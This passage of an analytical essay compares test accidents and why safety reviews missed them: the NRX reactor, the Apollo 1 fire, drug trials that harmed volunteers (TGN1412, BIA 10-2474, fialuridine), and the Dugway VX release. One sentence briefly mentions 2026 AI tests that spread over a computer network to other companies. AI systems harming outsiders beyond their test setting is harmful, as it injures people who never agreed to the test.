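Planners deserve the credit for distance and shielding. In the foreword to the review by McLaughlin and colleagues, Hugh Paxton recalls several accidental bursts at Los Alamos after the laboratory had moved its operators a quarter of a mile away. None did any harm. At Chalk River, the planners had surrounded the laboratory with about 4 miles of empty forest and printed the emergency procedures in the telephone directory. The cavern at Lucens and the containment building at Fermi 1 were also deliberate precautions. Fermi 1 needed containment because it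 was close to a large city.

The small size of early reactors reduced the danger to people further away, because a reactor's stock of short-lived radioactive material is roughly proportional to its power. NRX had about a hundredth of the power of a large modern plant. The planners deserve only part of the credit, since prototypes are usually small for reasons of cost as well as safety. Small size did not protect people standing beside the reactor, as the SL-1 accident showed.

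Luck also limited the harm, most obviously at NRX. The staff knew how to drain the heavy water quickly because they had done it the day before for an experiment. The one air-cooled fuel rod, probably the source of most of the airborne release, happened to be fresh, so it contained hardly any long-lived radioactive material. The experiment was meant to compare fresh rods with heavily used ones, so a used rod would presumably have been tested with air cooling later. If the accident had happened then, the release could have been much more harmful.

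NRX may also have caused a death that nobody could trace to it. Cross puts the combined radiation dose of everyone who dismantled the reactor at about 2,600 rem. They included a US Navy team led by Lieutenant James Carter, later the American president. If, as is usually assumed, 100 rem raises a person's risk of fatal cancer by about 5 percentage points and smaller doses carry proportionally smaller risks, the expected number of deaths from the clean-up is about one.

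## Apollo 1: a fatal ground test that was not classed as hazardous

The engineers who ran a launch rehearsal at Cape Kennedy, Florida, on 27 January 1967 thought it was safe, whereas the BORAX-I team had known their test was dangerous and kept everyone half a mile from the reactor. Three astronauts, Virgil Grissom, Edward White and Roger Chaffee, lay in the cabin of an Apollo spacecraft on top of an unfuelled rocket. At about 6:31 p.m. a fire started in the cabin. Rescuers took about five minutes to open the hatches, too late to revive the crew.

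### How the test escaped the label

Engineers called the rehearsal a plugs-out test because they would end it by disconnecting the spacecraft's cables to the ground and simulating a flight. According to the *Report of the Apollo 204 Review Board*, which came from NASA's official inquiry, the agency routinely classed a test as hazardous only if it involved a fuelled vehicle, propellants that ignite on contact, very cold liquids, high-pressure tanks, live explosive devices, or an altitude chamber (a sealed room that imitates the thin air of high altitude). The list did not include people shut in a cabin full of oxygen.

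The astronauts seem to have trusted the same rule. In September 1966 they asked to practise an emergency escape at the end of the plugs-out test, because a later rehearsal, which NASA had classed as hazardous, would use a fuelled rocket.

Early plans for the plugs-out test included equipment that would have interfered with closing the hatch. On 31 October 1966 the planners agreed to leave it out, as the astronauts and the test team wanted, so that the crew could go through the whole test as they would on launch day. As a result, the crew would be in oxygen behind a closed hatch. NASA's panel reviewing the test procedures later counted the closed hatch and the oxygen among the major changes in the philosophy of the test.

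These changes did not lead to a new safety review. An earlier review, for an uncrewed spacecraft, had found the plugs-out procedure non-hazardous. After that, the Kennedy Space Center Safety Office would see the procedure again only if someone changed it in a way that made it hazardous. North American Aviation, which built the spacecraft, was responsible for submitting hazardous procedures and did not submit this one. The safety staff could therefore have examined the new plan only if the engineers had already noticed its danger.

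An appendix to NASA's *Report of Apollo 204 Review Board* notes that safety staff on the Titan rockets, by contrast, reviewed every test procedure, whether or not the engineers thought it was hazardous.

### Fuel, oxygen and ignition

A fire needs fuel, oxygen and a source of ignition. NASA officials told a Senate committee that they believed they had eliminated every source of ignition and so had done enough to prevent a fire. According to NASA's *Apollo 204 Review Board Summary* (1968), an excerpt from the committee's report, this was the only explanation anyone offered for missing the hazard, and the committee did not find it adequate.

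The reasoning is valid because a fire needs fuel, oxygen and a spark. But the cabin had plenty of fuel and oxygen, so the crew's lives depended entirely on no spark occurring in a small space full of live wires. Nearly all the risk, in Ord and colleagues' terms, came from the chance that this argument was wrong, in which case the crew had almost no other protection.

The engineers had evidence for their confidence. They had insulated the wires with Teflon after tests showed that it was the material least likely to burn when a short circuit overheated it. In tests in pure oxygen at 5 pounds per square inch (psi), a current could melt a wire completely without starting a lasting fire in the bundle around it. *Apollo Expeditions to the Moon* explains that the cabin would be at 5 psi in space. On the launch pad it was at 16.7 psi, slightly above the pressure of the air outside. The oxygen in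 the cabin was therefore more than three times as dense as in the wire tests, and more than five times as dense as in ordinary air, which is only about a fifth oxygen.

Teflon resists fire, but it is also soft enough for a metal edge to wear through, and the engineers had not adequately allowed for this. Bare wire touching the spacecraft's structure makes an electric arc, and no circuit breaker acts fast enough to prevent one. In oxygen at 16.5 psi, sparks from an arc can ignite material several inches away. The Review Board found many examples of badly installed wiring, and investigators found a wrench socket left in the spacecraft.

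The cabin contained about 70 pounds of flammable nylon netting, foam and Velcro, according to *Where No Man Has Gone Before*, a history of the Apollo lunar missions. Some of the netting was there to keep dropped objects out of the equipment. The coolant, a mixture of water and glycol, left a flammable residue when it dried, and workers had recorded six leaks or spills, totalling 90 ounces. NASA and North American had different specifications for which flammable materials could go in the cabin and where.

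NASA had a reasonable case for using pure oxygen in space. The Board accepted that adding nitrogen or helium would reduce the risk of fire, but the technology for controlling a mixture of gases was immature and could have introduced other dangers. The argument is weaker for using pure oxygen at high pressure on the ground, since NASA had carried out a crewed test of the same spacecraft in ordinary air the previous October.

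### The fire, second by second

The astronauts started climbing into the cabin at 1 p.m., and technicians began filling it with oxygen at 2:45. A microphone that the crew could not switch off caused hours of radio trouble, and at 6:20 the test conductors stopped the countdown with ten minutes left while they worked on the problem. Times in the table start from when an astronaut first reported the fire.

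| Time from first report | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 seconds before | The spacecraft's electrical supply briefly fails |
| 0 | An astronaut calls out, probably "Hey" or "Fire" |
| 2–5 seconds | The crew report a fire in the cockpit |
| 6 seconds | Instruments show the cabin pressure rising |
| 7 seconds | The fire becomes intense and spreads along the left wall |
| 12 seconds | A second, garbled message begins |
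| 15 seconds | The cabin bursts at a pressure of at least 29 psi |
| 18 seconds | Voice and data from the spacecraft stop |
| 20 seconds | Oxygen runs short, and thick smoke and carbon monoxide form |
| 25 seconds | The air in the cabin is lethal |
| About 1 minute | Workers start trying to remove the hatches |
| About 5 minutes | All three hatches are open |
| 8–9 minutes | The first firemen arrive |
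| 12 minutes or more | The first doctors arrive |

The innermost hatch opened inwards, so even a slightly higher pressure inside the cabin held it shut. White, in the centre couch, was supposed to unlatch it while still strapped in. Witnesses watching on television saw what looked like White reaching for the handle, and investigators found his buckle still fastened. Chaffee stayed in his couch to maintain communications, as the emergency plan required. The plan's first step was for Grissom to open a valve to release the cabin pressure, but flames blocked his way to it. The Board calculated that opening the valve would have delayed the cabin's rupture by less than a second.

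Once the cabin burst, pressure no longer held the hatch shut, but by then fire filled the cabin and carbon monoxide was building up. The crew would probably have died even if pressure had never held the hatch shut, because it took at least 90 seconds to open and the air was lethal after 25 seconds.

Outside, the burst sent out a sheet of flame that charred the papers on the desk of the pad leader, Donald Babbitt, according to Air & Space Magazine's *Apollo's Worst Day*. Workers thought the spacecraft had exploded or was about to. They fled, then came back. The small room around the hatch was so full of smoke that they had to work by touch. Their gas masks, designed for toxic fumes, were inadequate for smoke this thick, and some workers could not get one to function at all. Five men took turns, each making several trips and retreating to breathe.

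They were also in danger from the escape tower on top of the spacecraft, which had a rocket meant to pull the crew clear of a failing launch. People on the pad feared that the flames would set it off and destroy much of the launch complex. The main rocket had no fuel, but the risk of an explosion was still greater than the test's classification implied.

The Board concluded that the crew died of asphyxia from toxic gases, and that burns contributed. It estimated that they lost consciousness 15 to 30 seconds after the first spacesuit failed, which happened before the cabin burst, and that nobody could have revived them after another four minutes. A trained rescue team with suitable masks might have got in before then. The missing precautions may therefore have deprived the crew of a chance of survival, though probably a slim one, given how quickly the air became lethal.

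### What the Review Board found

Investigators took the spacecraft apart over two months, removing more than 1,000 items and examining individual wires under magnification. They concluded that the fire probably started with an electric arc near the floor on the left side, by the equipment that controlled the cabin's air and temperature. The most likely place was where a power cable ran under the sharp edge of a small metal door. The fire had destroyed both the cable and the edge, so nobody could prove this, and the Board wrote that the failure "most likely will never be positively identified".

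John McCarthy, a research director at North American, suggested that Grissom had accidentally scuffed a wire as he moved about. Frank Borman, an astronaut who served on the Board, testified that there was no evidence for this, and a congressional committee rejected it. *Moonport*, a history of the Apollo launch facilities, reports that many people at the Kennedy Space Center still thought a scuffed wire had caused the spark, though they disagreed about how it had been scuffed.

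As at SL-1, the exact trigger matters less than the conditions that made the accident deadly. The manager who took over the Apollo spacecraft that April thought that not knowing the cause made things worse, because it meant several areas were probably flawed. The Board was more certain about how the fire spread. Investigators burned a full-scale model of the cabin with its contents in place, and the timing and pressure closely matched those of the real fire. They warned that laboratory tests on small samples could be misleading. A full-scale fire test before the accident, with no one inside, could have shown NASA how dangerous the cabin was.

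The Board called the test conditions extremely hazardous and found that the organisations responsible for the test had failed to recognise this. Those organisations had no procedure for a fire inside the cabin, and no fire, rescue or medical teams were present. All the Board's members were government employees, most of them from NASA, and Congress criticised NASA for this. But the Board's findings about NASA were severe, so there is little sign that it protected the agency.

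Haste seems to explain less of the accident than one might expect. The evening before the test, engineers issued 209 replacement pages for a 275-page procedure, too late for the staff to learn the procedure properly. The test also began without a signed list of the work that had to be finished first. But the procedures panel did not find that the late changes had contributed to the fire, and a week before the test, the testing had been five days ahead of schedule.

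### Earlier fires and the wrong lesson

Fires in oxygen-rich test chambers had already given NASA some warning. *Moonport* lists fires at Brooks Air Force Base in Texas, at a Navy diving unit in Washington in 1965, and at the AiResearch plant in Torrance, California, in 1964, 1965 and 1966. In a 1962 fire at Brooks, two men testing a spacesuit narrowly escaped from a chamber of pure oxygen. A similar fire had killed the trainee cosmonaut Valentin Bondarenko in 1961, but the Soviet government kept it secret.

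On the gradual-failure view, the American fires should have prompted a correction. One likely reason they did not is that they happened in test chambers. NASA already listed altitude-chamber tests as hazards, so the fires could seem to confirm its list. The fires also showed how fiercely things burn in oxygen once ignited, but this would have seemed irrelevant to engineers who thought they had eliminated ignition. Borman said none of them had seriously considered a fire in the spacecraft.

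NASA's past successes were also reassuring. The Senate committee blamed the overconfidence on a long history of using pure oxygen, at pressures up to 16.7 psi, without disaster. The Apollo cabin itself had been filled with pressurised oxygen four times in the altitude chamber, for a total of 6 hours and 15 minutes, about two and a half times as long as on the pad. But after four successes, Laplace's rule, which assumes no other knowledge, still gives a 1 in 6 chance of failure on the fifth attempt. NASA could also count its experience with earlier spacecraft, but their wiring and contents were different.

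The chamber tests were classed as hazardous because they took place in a chamber. The launch pad test used the same cabin, again with people and pressurised oxygen inside, and still carried a risk of fire, but it was not classed as hazardous because it did not use the chamber. Nobody therefore had to send the plan to the safety staff, write a procedure for a cabin fire or station rescuers nearby. These precautions might have exposed the mistake or reduced the harm from it.

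A list of known hazards works well for tests that resemble earlier ones, but it can fail when a test combines familiar things in a new way, because none of them triggers a review on its own. Sending every new kind of test to the safety staff would have helped, although they might still have missed the danger. It would also have been a lot of work, since many pre-launch tests involved doing something for the first time and engineers issued 623 change orders for this spacecraft after its delivery. But the decision to shut the crew in with oxygen was easy to pick out from the rest, and NASA had almost three months to review it.

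## Drug trials that injured their first volunteers after clean animal tests

NASA could have burned a full-scale Apollo cabin as a test before shutting a crew inside one, but drug developers can't fully test a drug's effect on people without giving it to people. Before that, they rely mainly on tests in animals and in cells in a dish. In three trials, in 1993, 2006 and 2016, drugs that animals had tolerated killed or gravely injured people who took them.

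### How researchers choose the first dose

*Estimating the Maximum Safe Starting Dose in Initial Clinical Trials* (2005), guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), describes the usual method. Researchers give animals a range of doses and find the highest one that causes no significant increase in harmful effects compared with untreated animals. This dose is called the no-observed-adverse-effect level, or NOAEL.

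They then convert it to a human equivalent. Small animals generally tolerate more of a drug per kilogram than large ones, so researchers divide the dose by a factor based on body surface area, which is 12.3 for mice, 6.2 for rats, 3.1 for monkeys and 1.8 for dogs. If several species give different answers, they use the lowest, unless they have reason to think that another species resembles humans more closely. Finally they divide by a safety factor, normally at least 10:

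*maximum first dose = NOAEL ÷ species factor ÷ safety factor*

The factor of 10 is a convention that allows for people being more sensitive than animals and for harms, such as headaches, that are hard to detect in animals. The guidance recommends a larger factor if the drug acts on something in the body that no earlier drug has targeted, if its harm comes on without warning signs, or if animals are poor models for it. It leaves the size of the larger factor to judgement and does not cover how quickly to raise the dose after the first one.

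### TGN1412: nine-tenths of the receptors at once

TGN1412 was an antibody that attached to CD28, a protein on the surface of T cells, the white blood cells that direct immune responses. A T cell normally needs a signal through another receptor before it responds, but TGN1412 could activate T cells without that signal. Its German developer, TeGenero, had observed that the drug mainly multiplied the T cells that restrain the immune system, and hoped to use it to treat leukaemia and autoimmune diseases.

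The main safety study used 26 monkeys and gave weekly infusions for four weeks. According to slides from the FDA, no monkeys died or showed signs of illness, their blood tests were normal, and nothing was wrong with their organs afterwards. Sims's *Calculation of the Minimum Anticipated Biological Effect Level (MABEL)* explains how the company used the monkey results to set a human dose, and what dose a different method would have given.

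| Step | Dose, mg per kg of body weight |
|---|---|
| NOAEL in monkeys | 50 |
| Human equivalent (divided by 3.1) | 16 |
| After the standard safety factor of 10 | 1.6 |
| Dose the volunteers received | 0.1 |
| Sims's estimate from how the drug works | 0.001 |

The company was cautious by the standard method, giving the men a sixteenth of the dose that the usual safety factor allowed. Its use of the surface-area conversion was also cautious, because the FDA's guidance says to compare very large proteins, such as antibodies, by body weight alone. That rule would have put the equivalent human dose at 50 mg per kg and the limit at 5 mg per kg, fifty times what the men received.

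Sims, who worked at the drug company AstraZeneca and belonged to an industry taskforce on early trials, starts from the opposite end. Instead of looking for the highest dose that seems safe, researchers estimate the lowest dose that would do anything at all in a person, a method that European guidelines took up in 2007. For TGN1412 the calculation is short. A dose of 0.1 mg per kg is 7 mg for a 70-kilogram man. Dissolved in about 2.5 litres of blood plasma, it gives a concentration *C* of 18.7 nanomoles per litre. The antibody occupies half of its receptors at a concentration *K* of 1.88, so the share it occupies is roughly

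*C/(C + K) = 18.7/(18.7 + 1.88) ≈ 0.9*

The first dose therefore bound about 90 percent of the CD28 receptors on the men's T cells. That much binding can be acceptable for a drug that blocks a receptor, since a blocked receptor does nothing, but TGN1412 activated its receptor. For drugs that do this, Sims suggests binding less than 10 percent of the receptors. For TGN1412, that would have meant a dose of about 0.001 mg per kg, a hundredth of what the men were given.

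A second estimate, of about 0.003 mg per kg, was based on a 2003 experiment in which the mouse antibody that TGN1412 was derived from made human T cells multiply. Nobody knew how the two antibodies compared in strength, so its agreement with the first estimate may be partly luck. But the experiment had been published three years before the trial, and the first estimate needed only ordinary measurements of the antibody and of human blood.

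### What happened in London

On 13 March 2006, at a private trials unit on the grounds of Northwick Park Hospital, six healthy men received TGN1412 and two received a placebo. Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues, the hospital doctors who took over the men's care, describe the next 30 days in *Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody* (2006).

Staff began the infusions at 8 a.m. and spaced them ten minutes apart. The earliest headache came 50 minutes after a dose, but staff had started the sixth infusion within 50 minutes of the first. All six men on the drug had symptoms within about an hour and a half. If staff had waited two hours after dosing the first of these men before dosing the next, the drug would probably have injured only one man.

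The men's T cells had set off a cytokine storm, a flood of the signalling proteins that drive inflammation. One of these proteins rose from about 3 picograms per millilitre of blood to 1,760 within an hour and nearly 4,700 within four. The men's blood pressure fell, their temperatures reached 40°C, and their lungs filled with fluid. One needed a ventilator after 12 hours, and by 16 hours all six were in intensive care. All needed machines to do the work of their kidneys. All six survived, though the two worst affected needed intensive organ support for 8 and 16 days, and one of them had dead tissue on his fingers and toes.

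The trial's own blood tests went to an outside laboratory, as the protocol required, so the results were not available while the men were deteriorating. They showed that within eight hours the men had lost about 97 percent of their lymphocytes, the group of white blood cells that includes T cells. The drug had temporarily raised lymphocyte counts in animals.

Regulators tested the same batch and found no contamination or dosing error. According to *New approaches needed to make sure Phase I trials are safe*, a British expert group concluded that the antibody had worked as designed and called drugs that act specifically on one species an inherent hazard.

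### Why the monkeys stayed well

Monkeys had looked like a good choice for testing TGN1412 because it attached to their T cells about as well as to human ones. After the trial, researchers checked whether a subtle difference in the receptor, CD28, had been missed. *Signaling Signatures and Functional Properties of Anti-Human CD28 Superagonistic Antibodies* compares CD28 from 25 monkeys with the human version and finds that the part outside the cell, where the antibody attaches, is identical. Yet monkey T cells did not respond when TGN1412 attached to them.

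The likely reason is that human T cells keep the CD28 receptor when they turn into effector memory T cells, while monkey T cells lose it. These memory cells have met an infection before and can act quickly when it returns, and they produce the strongest reaction in humans. Rodent tests could not have given a warning either. *TGN1412 Induces Lymphopenia and Human Cytokine Release in a Humanized Mouse Model* points out that laboratories keep rodents so free of infection that they never develop such cells.

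This explanation may be incomplete. The antibody also had to bind to other cells through its tail, and *Living in LALA land*, a review of antibody design, suggests that researchers have underestimated this part of the reaction. That would fit with how a successful test eventually worked. *"Cytokine storm" in the phase I trial of monoclonal antibody TGN1412* reports that human white blood cells released large amounts of cytokines when the antibody was fixed in place before the cells were exposed to it. That test would have predicted the disaster, and it also indicated that the men's dose was close to the one that stimulates the immune system most.

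A later review, *TGN1412: From Discovery to Disaster*, argues that a low-level release of cytokines in the monkeys should have prompted more caution. But the standard method for setting the first human dose is based on whether effects in animals are harmful, and the monkeys were healthy.

The antibody later returned to human testing as TAB08. BioCentury's *TGN1412* (2015) reports that the drug passed the first stage in 2013 without adverse effects, so people can evidently tolerate it at some dose.

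### BIA 10-2474: a safe start and a steep climb

In the trial at Rennes, in western France, the first dose and the next eleven dose levels caused no trouble. The drug, BIA 10-2474, was a painkiller from the Portuguese company Bial, meant to block FAAH, an enzyme that breaks down one of the body's own cannabis-like substances. The French medicines agency, ANSM, appointed twelve experts to look for the cause of the accident, and their findings are in its *Report by the Temporary Specialist Scientific Committee (TSSC)* (2016).

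Bial had run an unusually large programme of animal tests on the drug, using mice, rats, dogs and monkeys. Rats were the most sensitive, with a no-observed-adverse-effect level (NOAEL) of 10 mg per kg a day over three months. Dividing that by 6.2 to convert it to a human dose gives about 1.6 mg per kg, or about 96 mg for a person weighing 60 kg, which is close to the trial's highest planned dose of 100 mg. The first volunteers took 0.25 mg, one four-hundredth of that planned maximum.

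Ninety people took the drug between July 2015 and January 2016.

| Dose | Total per person | Serious neurological harm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 to 100 mg, once | Up to 100 mg | None |
| 2.5, 5 or 10 mg a day for 10 days | Up to 100 mg | None; two people had brief blurred vision at 10 mg |
| 20 mg a day for 10 days | 200 mg | None |
| 50 mg a day for 5 or 6 days | 250–300 mg | Five of six people ill, one of whom died |

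On the evening of 10 January 2016, after his fifth dose of 50 mg, one volunteer went into hospital in a serious condition. The trial's staff did not think the drug was responsible, and at 8 the next morning, before the results of his brain scan were in, they gave the other five their sixth dose. Four of those five soon fell ill too. The first man was brain-dead within three days of his first symptoms. Of the four, two got worse for several days and left hospital with lasting coordination and memory problems, and two had mild symptoms and recovered. Scans showed damage on both sides of the brain, in the hippocampus and the pons, a pattern the committee thought might be unique.

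Bial's animal data implied that a person would need between 10 and 40 mg to block FAAH completely. In the volunteers, the seemingly cautious starting dose of 0.25 mg blocked about half of it, and 5 mg blocked nearly all. The highest planned dose was therefore at least 20 times what seemed necessary, which the committee called "absolutely excessive". Nobody could have known this from the animal data, but the team was collecting the volunteers' blood results during the trial and did not revise the plan. It raised the daily dose by a factor of 2 at first and by 2.5 at the end, when caution suggests smaller steps. European guidelines addressed dose increases in 2017.

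### Other enzymes and a build-up in the body

The leading theory is that BIA 10-2474 did harm by blocking enzymes other than FAAH. FAAH belongs to a family of about 300 enzymes, and Bial had tested the drug against only a few of the others. It blocked some of them at 50 to 100 times the concentration that blocked FAAH. For a competing drug from Pfizer, the ratio was about 14,000. In 2017, researchers found that BIA 10-2474 blocked several fat-processing enzymes that another FAAH inhibitor did not. BioCentury's *Team describes off-target effects of Bial's FAAH inhibitor* (2017) reports that the researchers thought these effects "may have played a role".

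After about 18 months, the FDA and its European counterpart reached a firmer conclusion, attributing the harm to off-target toxicity specific to this drug, according to *Targeting the Endocannabinoid System in the Treatment of Posttraumatic Stress Disorder*. Hundreds of people had taken other FAAH inhibitors without similar injuries, which is good evidence that blocking FAAH was not the cause.

But off-target action does not by itself explain who was hurt. If 0.25 mg blocks half of FAAH's activity, and other enzymes need 50 to 100 times as much, then roughly 12 to 25 mg should block half of theirs. This estimate assumes that laboratory concentrations carry over to the brain. If it is about right, the volunteers who took 100 mg once, or 20 mg a day for ten days, were also exposed to off-target effects, and they stayed well.

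A build-up of the drug or its effects could explain the difference. After a single dose of 100 mg, the amount in the blood halved about every 10 hours, so less than a fifth would remain after a day, and with daily doses the level should have stopped rising by about the third. In the 50 mg group, levels were still rising slowly on the fifth and sixth days, probably because the body was already clearing the drug as fast as it could. FAAH also had not fully recovered 72 hours after a dose, when almost none of the drug was left in the blood. If the other enzymes recovered as slowly, each day's dose would have added to the damage from the day before.

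The two theories fit together well, but neither explains why 200 mg over ten days was harmless when 250 mg over five was fatal, or why one of the six had no symptoms. The committee thought it very unlikely that the cause was an infection, a reaction with food or other drugs, or an error in the capsules.

The animal tests also may not have been as clean as they seemed at the time. *Enhancing anandamide signalling through fatty acid amide hydrolase inhibition*, a recent review, notes deaths among the animals and signs of ataxia (loss of coordination) even below toxic doses. Ataxia was also among the main symptoms in Rennes, and *Acute Neurologic Disorder from an Inhibitor of Fatty Acid Amide Hydrolase*, by Kerbrat, Ferré and colleagues, describes it in three patients. The committee knew of the animal deaths and of brain damage in three rodents at very high doses, but did not think these findings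 should have stopped the trial. It warned that nearly every animal shows something wrong at such doses, so anyone who searches after an accident will find a match. The warning is fair, but the committee also judged the drug's animal record worse than those of its competitors.

### Fialuridine: harm that arrived after weeks

Fialuridine was a treatment for hepatitis B, a viral infection of the liver. The 1993 trial that made it notorious was a phase 2 trial, the stage at which researchers look for benefit in patients, rather than a first-in-human trial. *The utility of a differentiated preclinical liver model, HepaRG cells* reports that four earlier trials had found no toxicity. The 1993 trial was still a first test, because nobody had taken the drug for as long as the planned six months.

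Peltz and Glenn's *Fialuridine Induces Acute Liver Failure in Chimeric TK-NOG Mice* reports that the 15 patients did well for eight weeks, with less virus and few side effects. By week 13 the researchers had stopped the trial. Seven patients developed liver failure. Five of them died, and the other two survived with transplants.

The earlier trials had been less safe than they looked. In one set of 67 patients who took the drug for two to four weeks, none showed liver damage during treatment, but within six months three had died of liver disease and one of pancreatitis. *2′-Fluorinated nucleoside chemistry for new drug discovery* reports that investigators reinterpreted these deaths as possible delayed effects of the drug only after the disaster. Hepatitis B, the disease being treated, can itself destroy the liver, so it could have explained the liver deaths. On the gradual-failure view,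 the four deaths should have served as a warning, but nobody could have recognized it without knowing that the drug acted so late.

Fialuridine resembles a building block of DNA. Cells insert it into the DNA of their mitochondria, the structures that supply them with energy, and the mitochondria slowly fail. The drug enters human mitochondria through a transporter in their membrane that rodent mitochondria lack, according to *An Engineered Protein-Based Building Block (Albumin Methacryloyl)*. This explains why mice and rats showed no sign of liver damage, but it does not obviously explain the same result in dogs and primates, which is reported in *Evidence-based selection of training compounds for use in the mechanism-based integrated prediction*.

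### How rare such harm is

Most early drug trials are uneventful. *Quantifying the risks of non-oncology phase I research in healthy volunteers* (Emanuel, Bedarida and colleagues, 2015) pooled individual records from Pfizer's phase 1 trials (the first stage of human testing) of non-cancer drugs between 2004 and 2011. According to Pharmacy Times' *Early-Stage Drug Trials Deemed Safe for Healthy Patients*, the sample covered 394 trials and 11,028 volunteers, some of whom took part more than once. Nearly two-thirds of the volunteers had some adverse event.

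*Serious adverse events rare in healthy volunteers participating in Phase I trials*, in European Pharmaceutical Review, reports about 3 serious events per 1,000 participants, or about 33 in the whole sample. An event is serious if it kills, threatens life, disables, or puts someone in hospital. Half of the events, including a case of dengue fever, were unrelated to the drug or the study procedures. More than 100,000 healthy people a year take part in such trials worldwide, according to Penn Today. If Pfizer's rate held everywhere, about 150 of them a year would suffer a serious event connected with the trial.

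These figures are good evidence that the average volunteer runs a small risk. They are weaker evidence about disasters like London's, because those injure a whole group at once and the number of trials therefore matters more than the number of volunteers. If one trial in 130 ended that way, 394 trials would still have a 5 percent chance of including none. The true rate must be far lower, given how many trials take place and how few disasters are known, but the Pfizer sample alone cannot establish that. The sample also comes from one large, experienced company, and phase 1 includes many studies of drugs people have already taken.

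Trials that give a new drug repeatedly for the first time, as at Rennes, are a much smaller group. *Safety of healthy subjects in first-in-human multiple-dose studies* (Jung, Braun and Wensing, 2020) reviewed 13 years of these trials at one department of the drug company Bayer and could include 12 studies, in which 370 men received active drugs.

The risk is also much higher for some patients. *Risk and surrogate benefit for pediatric Phase I trials in oncology* covers 170 early trials of cancer drugs in 4,604 children and reports a rate of fatal side effects of about 2 percent. These children were gravely ill, and doctors expect cancer drugs to be toxic, so a death in one of these trials does not mean that the preclinical testing failed.

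### When the stand-in lacks what causes the harm

A safety factor protects people when they differ from the test animals only in how sensitive they are to the drug. If humans are five times as sensitive as monkeys, dividing the dose by 10 is enough. But in the London trial, the monkeys' memory cells lacked CD28, the antibody's target, so the dose that left the monkeys unharmed gave almost no information about what dose would harm a person. Dividing it by 10, or even by 160, could not make up for the missing information.

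An insensitive animal also makes a drug look safer than no animal test would. The better the animal tolerates the drug, the higher the NOAEL and the first human dose the formula allows. Choosing the most sensitive species helps only if at least one of the species tested has the feature that makes the drug toxic in humans. Fialuridine passed safety tests in four kinds of animal, but in Ord and colleagues' terms, those results are not independent arguments for safety if all four animals lacked the same feature.

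The wire tests before the Apollo fire also left out the dense oxygen in the real cabin. NASA could have tested the wires in that oxygen, but drug researchers can only partly imitate a human body, by putting human cells in a dish or an animal.

Such tests can reveal a drug's dangers. TGN1412 activated human cells in the laboratory when it was fixed to a surface, and fialuridine caused liver failure in Peltz and Glenn's mice, whose livers contained human cells. But the researchers who designed these tests already knew what the drugs did to people and which organ or cell to include. For BIA 10-2474, researchers still do not know for certain which enzyme they would need to test.

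## Whether the harm stays with insiders and test sites

Whether a test accident hurts outsiders depends partly on how much energy or poison it releases, but often more on how the harm spreads and who is in its path. The drugs in the London and Rennes trials could injure only the people who took them, while Castle Bravo's fallout reached islanders and fishermen who had nothing to do with the test.

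### How harm travels

Blast, heat and direct radiation fade with distance. Radiation from a small source weakens with the square of the distance, so a person ten metres away receives about a hundredth of the dose at one metre. This helps explain why only the men handling the demon core received quickly fatal doses.

Wind and water can carry fallout or a chemical much further. The material thins out as it travels, but unevenly, because rain can wash it out of the air in one place and grazing animals can take in a great deal of it.

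A germ multiplies in each person it infects, so the amount that escapes hardly limits the eventual harm.

Some tests take place among the public, where distance gives no protection. A computer network can also remove the protection of distance, as it did in the 2026 AI tests that reached other companies.

| How harm travels | What protects outsiders | How the protection can fail | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
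| Energy that fades with distance | Distance and shielding | The release happens in the wrong place | SL-1 and Apollo 1 (insiders only); Long March 3B |
| Material in wind or water | Distance, containment, weather rules | The material travels further or in another direction | Castle Bravo, Dugway |
| Agents that copy themselves | Isolation, vaccination | One infected person leaves | Aralsk |
| Direct contact, in tests among the public | The machine's safeguards and its operator | Both fail at once | Tempe |

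### What an exclusion zone assumes

If the forecast used to set an exclusion zone is too low, people outside the zone are safe only if its margin for error is wide enough. Some kinds of harm require a much wider margin than others.

For blast, *The Effects of Nuclear Weapons*, a standard American manual, gives the distance *d* at which an explosion produces a given pressure as

*d = d₁ W^(1/3)*

where *W* is the yield in kilotons and *d₁* is the distance for one kiloton. The cube root appears because the blast spreads through a volume, which grows as the cube of the distance. If a bomb yields 2.5 times its forecast, as Bravo did, each level of blast damage reaches about 36 percent further. People at one and a half times the expected distance would still be outside it.

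The area of heavy fallout grows faster with yield than the area of blast damage does. If fission supplies the same share of the energy, a bomb with 2.5 times the yield produces 2.5 times as much radioactive debris. That debris can contaminate roughly 2.5 times the area to the same level, whereas the area of blast damage grows only 1.8-fold. If the fallout pattern kept its shape, it would be 58 percent longer and wider, and the same margin of one and a half times would be too small. These fallout figures are approximate because a bigger cloud rises higher and spreads its debris differently.

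Both calculations assume that the forecast was wrong only about the yield. A zone also depends on where the release happens and how the harm spreads afterwards, and errors in predicting those can be far larger than 58 percent.

### Dugway: a spray released too high

On 13 March 1968, an Air Force jet sprayed 320 gallons of the nerve agent VX over Dugway Proving Ground, an Army test range in Utah. The nearest sheep, about 27 miles away, began to die the next day.

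The Army had prepared carefully. Utah Farm Bureau News (1968) printed its statement that the team had tested the system once with water and seven times with a harmless substitute. Such trials measured the size of the droplets, which determines how fast they fall. Ignoring turbulence, a droplet drifts a distance of

*wind speed × release height ÷ falling speed*

so the same droplet drifts ten times as far if it starts ten times as high. The plan was to spray from 150 feet. But later reports, which Woolf (1998) described in *Army*, indicated that a tank malfunctioned and went on spraying as the jet climbed away.

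The wind then shifted and blew from the west, towards the sheep. At 25 miles an hour, the top of the range the Army gave for steady winds that day, it would have carried the agent to them in just over an hour. A droplet released at 150 feet would have had to fall at less than half an inch a second to stay up that long. The extra height therefore made a long drift much easier. A rain shower may have brought the agent down onto the grass and snow the sheep were eating.

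About 6,400 sheep died within a week, according to Axios' *Flashback* (2024), and ranchers slaughtered another 600 that could no longer move or eat. The Army has never accepted responsibility, but its own researchers found VX in snow and grass from the area and called the evidence "incontrovertible" in a 1970 report. Smithsonian magazine's *How the Death of 6,000 Sheep Spurred the American Debate* adds that a federal disease laboratory matched the effects in the dead sheep to an Army sample of the agent. The cloud's exact path is less certain.

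It is also unclear whether the agent hurt anyone. Doctors examined people in the valley, and military experts reported no illness from nerve agent. Davidson (1993), in *Like Sheep to the Slaughter?*, reports that a resident, Ray Peck, ate a handful of fresh snow that morning. Peck's family fell ill with what Army documents describe as possible symptoms of low exposure. Other scientists now consider the Army's blood tests inconclusive, and the Army did follow-up tests on livestock but not on the residents.

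### Aralsk: a disease that left by ship

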